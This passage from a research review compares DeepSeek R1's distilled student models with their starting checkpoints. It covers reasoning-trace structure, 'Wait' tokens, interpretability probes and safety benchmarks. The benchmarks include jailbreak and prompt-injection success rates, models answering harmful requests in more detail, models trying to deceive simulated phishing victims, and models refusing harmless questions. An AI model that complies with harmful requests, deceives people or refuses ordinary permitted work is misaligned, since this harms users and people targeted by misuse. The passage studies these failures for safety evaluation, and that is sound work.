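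The wrong-answer traces are a harder test than Lippmann and Yang's because they are real failed attempts, and the error could be anywhere in them. Training on them still gave most of the benefit, as did training on traces without "wait", "but" and similar words. Shuffling the steps, however, removed the whole benefit, even though it kept every sentence.

Small differences in this table mean little. Removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the average score by 4.0 points, removing half lowered it by 0.4, and removing all of them lowered it by 3.3, so the loss doesn't grow steadily as more keywords are removed. The average weights four tests equally, and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The losses from damaged structure are much larger than this noise.

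The students also learned the phrases from traces in which the phrases no longer made sense, and copying them did not help. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92 percent of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues had cut the traces wherever the reasoning doubled back or checked itself, so most of the pieces presumably began with such a word. When they deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used reflective keywords 45 times as often as the original model but scored 3.2 points lower.

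Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. The claim about content goes too far, because the student scored only 2.7 when every digit in its training traces was random. It seems fairer to say that a student can learn from traces with many local errors as long as each step depends on the one before.

They also come close to providing the comparison missing from Lippmann and Yang's experiment. The same model scored 84.8 percent on MATH500 before fine-tuning, 70.4 percent after fine-tuning on short, conventional solutions, and 89.2 percent after fine-tuning on QwQ's long traces. Training on correct worked solutions is evidently not enough to raise the score, though the two datasets differ in length and source as well as in how much backtracking they contain.

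### Several attempts in one trace

The useful procedure may consist largely of making several attempts at a problem and recognising a good one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 8, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and some problems are out of reach, but the gain can still be large. Hu, Lu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 R1 traces, found that before this training the model solved 16.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems on a single try and 46.9 percent at least once in eight tries. The base model can thus solve many problems that it usually gets wrong.

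Li and colleagues made a related comparison on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. One response from a student of R1 was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 responses from the model before fine-tuning, as picked by a checker with access to the correct answer. The student had no such checker, so it must have been able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at least some of the time.

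*ReJump* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It represents each trace as a tree of steps and the model's jumps between them. In most comparisons, the structure of a distilled model's reasoning was closer to its teacher's than to its base model's. Each solution the distilled models tried was less likely to be correct than one from the base models, but they gave more correct final answers because they tried more solutions and more varied ones. On this account, words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" often mark where one attempt stops and another starts. A student could make the same switch with other words or none, which would explain why removing the keywords from the training data did so little harm.

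### The case for mimicry

If checking were part of a model's reasoning, the model would check more on hard problems than on easy ones. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, using problems that psychologists had already timed people solving, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes.

They ran 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six R1-distilled models, and six instruct models from the same families. They measured effort by the number of tokens in a reasoning model's trace, or the length of an instruct model's whole response. They then computed the correlation r between the logarithm of this number and the logarithm of the time people took. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's effort followed human difficulty perfectly, and 0 would mean no correlation between the two.

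| Models | Average r with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Instruct models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| R1-distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |

R1 writes more about problems that take people longer, and its students do so much less consistently. The students' effort on each problem also correlated only weakly with R1's (0.32). The instruct models' correlation was slightly higher (0.39), though the difference may be due to chance. Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the students' failure to match R1 to fine-tuning, which gives useful and useless tokens equal weight, whereas R1's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

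The explanation is plausible, but two of their other claims are weaker. One is that the students fell below their pre-distillation level. However, they compare every student except the 70-billion-parameter Llama with an instruct model that was not its starting checkpoint.

They also report that students multiply the length of their responses by about 2.44 regardless of how hard the problem is. That number comes from comparing tokens per correct answer across the six pairs of models, so it does not show what happens from one problem to the next. In fact, a constant multiplier would leave the correlation unchanged. If C is the instruct model's length on a problem, then

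log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

which shifts every value by the same amount. The students would then have the instruct models' correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.34. They must be stretching some problems more than others, in a way that doesn't follow human difficulty.

Most of these problems are also easy for the models. Across a wider range of difficulty, students do write more on harder problems. The student that Hu, Lu and colleagues trained wrote about 4,200 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 14,000 on the much harder AIME 2024. Those are 7 and 12 times the base model's averages, so the ratio rose with difficulty. Perhaps the students can tell an olympiad problem from a routine one but judge finer differences badly.

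R1 itself also checks more than it needs to. Lippmann and Yang print a trace in which R1 calculates that a quarter of 16 balls is 4, then confirms this about half a dozen times, including once with fractions and once with equations. Some of the students' needless checking therefore accurately copies R1's.

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder failure in small distilled models, which it calls "formalistic long-time thinking". In one example, the user asks how to describe a computer science degree without saying "computer" or "science". The model finds some usable wording, then continues with "Alternatively", "Wait, perhaps I could say that" and "I think another way" until it reaches its length limit, and never answers. In another, it repeats the same sentence about positions around a circle.

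Measurements by Yin and colleagues support the complaint, though not for R1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sky-T1, a dataset built from QwQ's traces, lowered its score on mathematics from 47.0 to 44.0 percent and on following English instructions from 76.2 to 31.6 percent. Yin and colleagues then built their own traces with ordinary instruct models and a search procedure. When an attempt reached a wrong answer, the procedure could go back and insert "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again". Training on these traces instead raised the two scores to 51.4 and 76.6 percent. Small student models may benefit from seeing such phrases after real errors, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

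Small models do not always fail this way. Lippmann and Yang's 3-billion-parameter student gained 32 points on MATH500 after training on R1's traces. Yin and colleagues' counts of unanswered problems come mainly from a later stage of preference training, so they do not show how often distillation alone causes endless reflection.

### Blocking "Wait"

Researchers can also stop a trained model from writing words such as "Wait". The model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and setting the score for "Wait" to a large negative number makes it choose a different token.

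Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked 17 words in this way, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". They tested QwQ-32B, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B on three sets of competition mathematics. Blocking the words shortened traces by 13 to 31 percent and changed accuracy by about −3 to +6 points. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025, for example, rose from 66.7 to 68.0 percent, but it fell to 40.0 percent when they instead prompted the model to skip its reasoning. The answer clearly depends on the trace as a whole, but it depends little on these words.

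Models can still check their work when reflection markers are suppressed. In one solution, Qwen3-32B noticed a false root and discarded it without using any of the suppressed markers. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) found the same across four benchmarks and two model sizes. Suppressing the markers preserved or improved performance in several settings.

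However, Wang and colleagues describe all three of their text models as trained with RL, unlike R1's students. When Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked the distinctive words of a student trained only on R1's traces, it lost about 11 points on AIME 2024, which left it roughly level with DAPO-32B, the best of their zero-RL models on that test. A model that has only imitated traces may depend more on their exact wording than one also trained with RL. But the two studies' lists of banned words differ, and both include "but", which has many uses besides reflection, so some of the loss may come from forcing the model into awkward sentences.

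*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of DeepSeek's own distilled models, wrote progressively less as suppression was extended from "wait" to include "alternatively" and then "but". These words evidently help keep a reasoning trace going, whether or not the extra text is useful.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) treats "wait" as an overconfident reflex. In 6,023 responses from a reasoning model, "wait" made up 37 percent of the thinking words, and the model gave it an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. That average is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only places where the model did write "wait", and the word was bound to be likely there. The word could be just as predictable when it begins a well-timed check.

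Blocking a word can show whether a model needs that word but not whether it needs to reflect, because it may reflect in other words. To find out what happens inside the model when it writes the word, researchers have to examine its internal state. Kou and colleagues cite mixed results: reflections after a first answer mostly confirm it, but changes of direction occur where measurements of the internal state show the model's belief shifting.

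### Comparing a student with its original

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, which hold what the model has computed so far. Individual numbers rarely mean anything, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that appear in recognisable situations, such as when the model starts a re-check.

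A crosscoder is a small network that finds features in two models at once. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used one to compare the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen students with their base models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations halfway through the layers, a_A for the base model and a_B for the student. It turns these into a single list of 32,768 feature strengths:

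f = ReLU(E_A a_A + E_B a_B + b)

Here E_A, E_B and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both models' activations from the same list f, using one set of patterns, D_A, for model A and another, D_B, for model B. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active at a time.

If a feature matters only to the student, the crosscoder has no reason to spend anything on it when rebuilding the base model, and its pattern there shrinks towards zero. Baek and Tegmark therefore rank each feature k by the student's share of its total size:

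share = ‖D_B,k‖ / (‖D_A,k‖ + ‖D_B,k‖)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means almost only the student uses it. The crosscoder was trained on 200 million tokens of R1's traces from OpenThoughts-114K and 200 million tokens of general text.

Most features had a share near 0.5, so distillation left many of the model's internal features in place. The features most specific to the students included one for self-reflection, often active around "wait", and one for verifying a computation. GPT-4o-mini generated these labels from examples of text where the features were active.

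Baek and Tegmark then tested whether the features affected the student's output. They switched off features that were more specific to the student than to the base model and often active at "Wait". The student's score for writing "Wait" dropped sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. Strengthening a different, single feature made the student reason at extreme length about "What is 5-1?", checking its answer many times. Strengthening a feature for deduction shortened the student's reasoning. When asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the student normally found 64 quickly but then considered multiplication and tried a general formula. With the deduction feature strengthened, it answered after a few lines.

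This shows that distillation created or greatly strengthened internal features that produce reflective writing. It doesn't show that these features improve reasoning, because Baek and Tegmark measured the score for "Wait" and the length of the trace, and a feature for a verbal tic could affect both. They also chose to switch off features that were stronger in the student, which makes the comparison between the two models partly circular.

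### Where "Wait" arises

*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao et al., 2026) tracks the word "Wait" through the 28 layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, to see which words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The paper applies the lens just before each of 535 occurrences of "Wait" in solutions to primary-school mathematics problems.

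They describe three stages:

| Layers | What the logit lens finds |
|---|---|
| 8–15 | a signal for how much to think, with words such as "detailed" or "concise" |
| 16–21 | connecting words, with "but" and "however" competing against "so" and "therefore" |
| 22–27 | "Wait" and similar words, rising until the model is likely to write one |

The researchers found the signal in layers 8 to 15 by giving the model pairs of prompts, one asking for detailed reasoning and one for concise reasoning, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, similar to those other researchers have studied for compliance with harmful requests. Adding this direction in those layers made "but" more likely relative to "so" in the middle layers and "Wait" more likely at the end, while subtracting it had the opposite effect. The same pattern held for "Hmm",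 for medical questions and, in somewhat different layers, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

These interventions are good evidence that a signal about how long to think helps cause the model to write "Wait". The order of the later stages is less certain, because the logit lens can detect only what corresponds to a word in the vocabulary, and "but" may come before "Wait" only because the two are near-synonyms at that point in a sentence. Du and colleagues also include "Wait" in their set of turning-point words, though they track the overlap separately.

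They interpret the sequence as a human-like progression from monitoring one's thoughts to correcting them. But the signal they manipulated came from requests for longer or shorter reasoning, not from mistakes, so the student may write "Wait" partly because of a signal to produce a long trace. Inserting errors into partial solutions, as Kou and colleagues did with OLMo-3, could test whether the early layers also respond to mistakes.

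## How do DeepSeek's distilled models score on safety tests?

DeepSeek's distilled models give more unsafe responses on most safety tests than instruct models of similar size from the same family, even though they often re-check their work. Estimates of the gap range from about 60 percentage points to none, and the distilled models do better on a few tests. Much of this variation depends on which model researchers choose for comparison. Only R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from an instruct model, so it shows most clearly how distillation affects a model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

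### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this student and its starting checkpoint, Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested R1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Their paper first appeared in February 2025, and they revised it that November.

The safety evaluation used four sets of harmful tasks. AirBench has 5,694 requests that conflict with government regulations or company policies. The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, each for a different known technique. The code-interpreter test has 500 requests to write or run malicious code. In the phishing test, the tested model receives instructions to deceive a victim played by another language model, and a conversation counts as safe only if the tested model never tries. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives safety rates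 in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| MITRE | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student scored below the original Llama on all four, but not all of the drops are equally reliable. If two models have safety rates p₁ and p₂ on n prompts each, the standard error of the difference, which indicates how far it would vary by chance, is roughly

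√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The standard error of the drop is 0.9 points for AirBench, 3.1 for MITRE and 3.0 for the code-interpreter test. The drops of 6.9 points on AirBench and 27.2 on the code-interpreter test are much too large to be chance. The drop of 4.8 on MITRE is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 behaved safely in only eight of 200 conversations, so its score could not fall much further.

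The losses are also uneven within each test. Three of the five categories in the code-interpreter test account for over 90 percent of the drop. For example, the share of unsafe responses rose from 41 to 77 percent in the social-engineering category, but only from 31 to 33 percent in the container-escape category. On AirBench, the original Llama was more than 20 points safer in some categories, including security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

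The student did better than Llama 3.3 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. On 810 jailbreaks from a set called WildGuard, both models failed most of the time, but the ASR fell from 82.1 percent for Llama 3.3 to 74.6 percent for the student. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that distillation made the model less safe in every test. By the same calculation, the improvement is nearly four standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the drop on MITRE. Zhou and colleagues observed that reasoning models sometimes flag a request as dangerous in the trace and then respond fairly safely, which may explain the improvement.

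The student did worse on prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains instructions that conflict with its task. Its attack success rate rose from 25.1 to 39.0 percent on 251 cases. This test measures whose instructions a model follows more than whether it refuses, so the result isn't direct evidence about refusal.

Distillation did not make the student more willing to answer harmless prompts. Of the 250 in XSTest, Llama 3.3 fully or partly refused 8 and the student 13. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, for example, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information. The difference of five prompts could easily be chance, and Llama 3.3 refused so few that the student could not have improved much. Still, the results give no sign that the student gave up safety in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals.

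A separate comparison of the same two models points to a moderate loss of safety. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pick the safer response in 350 pairs selected with a safety classifier. Llama 3.3 won 45.7 percent and the student 32.3 percent, and the rest were presumably ties. The student's 32.3 percent is a win rate, though a caption in the paper presents it as the share of the student's responses that were safe. A safe response can still lose if GPT-4o judges the other one safer.

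### More useful answers to harmful requests

A safety rate counts vague and detailed unsafe answers equally. To measure how helpful the unsafe answers were, Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench questions that both Llama 3.3 and the student had answered unsafely. They scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a response. The student's answers scored higher than Llama 3.3's on both. R1's answers also scored higher than V3's, and they noticed that the reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and better organised.

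Reward models often favour long, well-structured text, so these scores may exaggerate the practical difference. The phishing test also grades a model's persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5. The average rose from 1.61 for Llama 3.3 to 1.96 for the student, and from 2.17 for V3 to 2.89 for R1. The safety rate on this test could hardly fall any further, but the attempts at deception became more skilful. However, the grader was Llama 3.3 itself, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

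### Scores for all six students

Jiang and colleagues tested R1 and all six of DeepSeek's original distilled models on StrongReject, a set of 310 plain harmful requests, and on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated the reasoning trace and the answer together. For 60 of the StrongReject requests, they also sampled five responses per request from each model and counted how often all five were safe.

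| Model | StrongReject, % safe | WildJailbreak, % safe | All five responses safe, % of 60 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 | 18.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 | 26.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 | 31.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 | 78.3 |

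Every distilled model is far less safe than R1 on plain requests, but the 70-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than R1 on jailbreaks. Larger distilled models tend to be safer, though the largest is also the only one that began as an instruct model, which may explain its lead as much as its size does.

Testing only one response per request can miss unsafe behavior, as the last column shows. The 70-billion-parameter student was safe in 60.0 percent of its sampled responses. If every response had the same independent chance of being safe, all five would be safe for only 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, of requests. In fact, all five were safe for 33.3 percent, so the student consistently refuses some requests and answers others most of the time. A user who asked five times would still get at least one unsafe response for two thirds of the requests.

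A model can produce long reasoning traces and still score much higher. QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 97.1 percent on StrongReject in the same tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek built from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50.5 percent. The models differ in both training and starting checkpoint, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those differences.

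### A test in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap nearly disappears and, on one measure, reverses. It compares the six students with instruct models from the same families on a two-part Chinese test. The multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content, and the open questions test whether it declines to give responses it shouldn't. Each cell in the table gives the instruct model's result and then the student's, in percent.

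| Student | Risky content identified | Risky questions refused | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

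After distillation, the average rate of identifying risky content fell only from 76.17 to 74.00 percent, and the refusal rate from 60.65 to 59.36 percent. The rate of responsibly guiding the user fell more, from 55.58 to 50.65 percent. The share of harmful responses also fell, from 5.58 to 3.13 percent. Zhang and colleagues list this decrease among the negative effects of distillation, although they acknowledge elsewhere that a lower share of harmful responses is better.

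The smallest model accounts for more than half of that improvement, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gave so many harmful responses. Harmful responses became slightly more common in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter pairs. The percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions, which would mean that harmful responses rose from zero to six in the 14-billion pair and from zero to four in the 32-billion pair.

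The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which allows a true before-and-after comparison, had mixed results. It became worse at identifying risky content, especially discrimination, where its accuracy fell from 76.5 to 62.2 percent. But it refused slightly more of the risky questions and gave half as many harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese and that training on DeepSeek's data helped them understand the questions better. That would also explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved so much on the multiple-choice part. If so, the gains reflect better Chinese more than a stronger tendency to refuse, and they are weak evidence of how the models would behave in English.

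### Lost, or never given?

Zhang and colleagues call the instruct models in their table the "base models" of the students, but apart from the largest Llama, DeepSeek fine-tuned ordinary base or mathematics models. An instruct model from the same family is then more like a sibling than a parent. If S stands for a model's safety rate, the gap between a student and its instruct sibling has two parts:

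S(instruct) − S(student) = [S(instruct) − S(start)] + [S(start) − S(student)]

The first bracket is safety that the sibling gained from training the student never had, so only the second bracket is a loss from distillation. If the instruct model were safe 90 percent of the time, the base model 30 percent and the student 50 percent, the student would trail its sibling by 40 points even though distillation had made it 20 points safer than the base model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the instruct model is the starting checkpoint, so the first bracket is zero and the whole gap is a loss from distillation.

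*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap in this literature. Safety on a set of harmful prompts called HADES falls from about 80 percent for instruct models to about 20 percent for DeepSeek's students. The paper presents this as the effect of converting instruct models into reasoning models, but it tested only the students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made none of those from an instruct model. For the smallest student, the paper measures "drift" from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general chat model, although the student's actual starting checkpoint was the mathematics base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The 60-point gap may be real for someone choosing between the two kinds of model, but it has no clear meaning as an estimate of how much safety distillation removed, because nobody measured the starting checkpoints on this test.

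In other parts of the same audit, the students were less cautious than the instruct models on some tests and more cautious on others. Under neutral instructions, the students wrote toxic text slightly more often, scoring 20.3 percent against 17.7 percent for the instruct models. They disclosed less private information, with a leak rate of 49.7 percent after examples that encouraged disclosure, compared with 96.5 percent for the instruct models. But they refused 32.0 percent of harmless questions about everyday morality, while the instruct models refused 0.5 percent.

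*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right comparison for the Qwen students. It names the base versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B as the originals, and it reports cases in which distillation did no harm. In some tests that added text to each harmful request to encourage the model to comply, the 32-billion-parameter student was safer than its base. DeepSeek's later student, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, also did better than Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On one set of requests, it gave unsafe responses 9.0 percent of the time, against 16.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. However, Qwen3-8B is not the student's starting checkpoint, since both models were trained from the same base.

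Li, Zhen and colleagues describe the improvement from distillation as negligible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also call it negligible for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose safety fell sharply in one of their tests, so it's hard to tell whether the two Qwen models stayed about the same or got worse.

The collapse occurred on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, where the Llama model's ASR rose from 7.9 to 58.6 percent, again with the added encouragement. Li, Zhen and colleagues name the original as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from the later Llama 3.3. If the team really tested the older model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, though the change of version alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 51 points. The drop in safety on AirBench was only 6.9 points, probably in part because Llama 3.3 already answered nearly half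 of those requests unsafely, which left less room for a decline.

Even a correct comparison with a base model would need careful interpretation, because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it, and a judge may label the resulting text safe because it helps nobody. The base model could then have a high safety rate without any tendency to refuse. In Jiang and colleagues' paired comparison, the 70-billion-parameter student beat Llama-3.1-70B, the base model behind Llama 3.3, in 76.6 percent of cases. This suggests that the student still has much of what Meta's safety training added, although part of its advantage may come from its ability to hold a conversation.

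The students made from base models also seem to have learned to refuse. Jiang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's safety rate on StrongReject rose from 36.4 to 99.7 percent when they made it skip its trace. It must have learned refusals either from its base model's pretraining data or from the general conversations among DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. It is therefore too strong to say that these students were never given the ability to refuse. But as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for them, and they don't reliably refuse after a long trace.

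Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that distilled models keep their original safety mechanisms, but that reasoning masks them. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models each gave harmful responses to 29 percent of AdvBench requests, and adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut this to 1 percent. The models also became safer when the researchers removed parts of the network that were important for reasoning, but not when they removed parts at random.

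These results show that the two students can refuse, but not that they learned to do so from earlier safety training. The same paper acknowledges that DeepSeek did not build the distilled series on safety-trained models. A model that sees examples of refusals may simply imitate them. Li, Si and colleagues also chose which parts to remove by protecting those most active on safety data built from AdvBench, which was one of the two sets they then used to measure the improvement.

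### Comparisons that favour reasoning models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025), a paper from the LLMSEC workshop on language-model security, found reasoning models slightly safer than their non-reasoning counterparts. It tested three pairs of models with 35 kinds of adversarial prompt. The average attack success rate was 42.5 percent for the reasoning models and 45.5 percent for the others.

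| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | ASR, ordinary | ASR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | 39.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 49B | 58.6 | 53.5 |

None of these reasoning models is one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the result doesn't contradict the safety losses in the distilled Llama. But it counts against the idea that training a model to reason must make it less safe. The pairs are only roughly matched, since NVIDIA's model is smaller than its counterpart and the Qwen pair consists of a programming model and a general reasoner. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of prompt. For example, the reasoning models complied with requests for malicious code 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for their counterparts, but their ASR was 32 points higher on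 one type of automated jailbreak.

Whether R1 is safer than V3 depends on the test. R1 is safer in Krishna and colleagues' tests and on AirBench, where it leads by 51.6 to 38.8 percent, but it is much less safe on the code-interpreter test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests without the external filter, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, 25.2 percent of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with about 15 percent of V3's.

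### What the judge reads

Automated judges make enough mistakes to affect safety scores. Jiang and colleagues checked four of them against human labels on 272 responses from six reasoning models, after discarding the hardest cases, another 88 responses that were too ambiguous to label. A program that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 70.2 percent of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool and a classifier from the HarmBench test both reached about 81 percent, and Llama Guard reached 88.2 percent.

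Such errors don't necessarily create a gap between two models. If a judge mislabels a share e of both safe and unsafe responses, and does so equally for both models, then

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

With a judge error rate of e = 0.12, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.6, so equal errors make a loss look smaller than it is. Unequal errors are a bigger problem, because a student's long trace may be harder to judge than an instruct model's short refusal.

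Scores from different papers are even harder to compare because the judges and the requests vary. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a difference of around 10 percent between scores from a DeepSeek judge and those from GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded unsafely to 64 percent of StrongReject requests, while Li, Si and colleagues found that it did so for 29 percent of AdvBench requests.

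Researchers also differ on whether to score the model's reasoning trace. Zhou and colleagues scored the traces and answers of the 70-billion-parameter distilled model separately, and the traces were less safe than the answers on every test they compared.

| Test | Answer, % safe | Trace, % safe |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 28.7 | 15.3 |

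In some cases, the model generated harmful details in the trace and refused only at the end. In others, it identified the problem early and looked for a safer way to help, but included related information that the judge marked as unsafe. Harmful details in the trace matter because anyone who runs these models can read it.

Jiang and colleagues' results for R1 and its students show how much the scoring rule can matter. On StrongReject, 41.1 percent of responses had both a safe trace and a safe answer, and another 22.4 percent had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. So 63.5 percent of responses are safe if only the answer counts, and 41.1 percent are safe if the trace must be safe too. On WildJailbreak, the corresponding figures are 57.1 and 49.0 percent.

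Li, Zhen and colleagues count a response as safe only if both its reasoning trace and its answer are safe. Instruct models produce no trace, so only the distilled models can fail on that part, which probably widens the gap reported for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The main scores from Zhou and colleagues and from Kini and colleagues are based only on the answer, so unsafe traces cannot explain the gaps they report.

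## Do models trained on the open R1 datasets also lose safety?

Most models trained on the open R1 datasets lose safety, and some lose far more than DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama did. The effect of the training is also easier to isolate than in DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, because s1.1 and the OpenThinker models started from Qwen2.5 instruct models that already refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Their training data are also public and consist of mathematics, code, science and puzzles.

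### Refusals before and after training

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these students and the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the exact models they started from. It tested them on plain harmful requests from StrongReject and jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o judged whether they refused. It also used IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about form, such as ending with a set phrase. A response passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

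| Model | Training data | StrongReject, refused | WildJailbreak, refused | IFEval, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | (starting checkpoint) | 95.2 | 10.7 | 67.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | OpenThoughts-114K | 37.3 | 12.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | (starting checkpoint) | 95.0 | 13.3 | 77.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | OpenThoughts-114K | 46.0 | 5.8 | 54.2 |
| s1.1-32B | s1K-1.1 | 49.4 | 4.9 | 37.3 |
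| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | (starting checkpoint) | 95.6 | 19.5 | 89.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 89.2 | 28.3 | 76.9 |

The three open-data students lost between 46 and 58 points on StrongReject, which is more than chance can explain. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 480, but StrongReject has only 313 prompts, so the team probably sampled some prompts several times. Even with only 60 different prompts, the standard error of each drop would be about 7 points.

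DeepSeek's Llama lost only 6.5 points on the same test. Its size, its low learning rate or the general conversation in its training data could have protected it, but the comparison can't separate their effects. The Llama's score also depends heavily on how it is scored. Jiang and colleagues, who used a different judge and also counted the reasoning trace, had rated only 55.3 percent of its responses safe.

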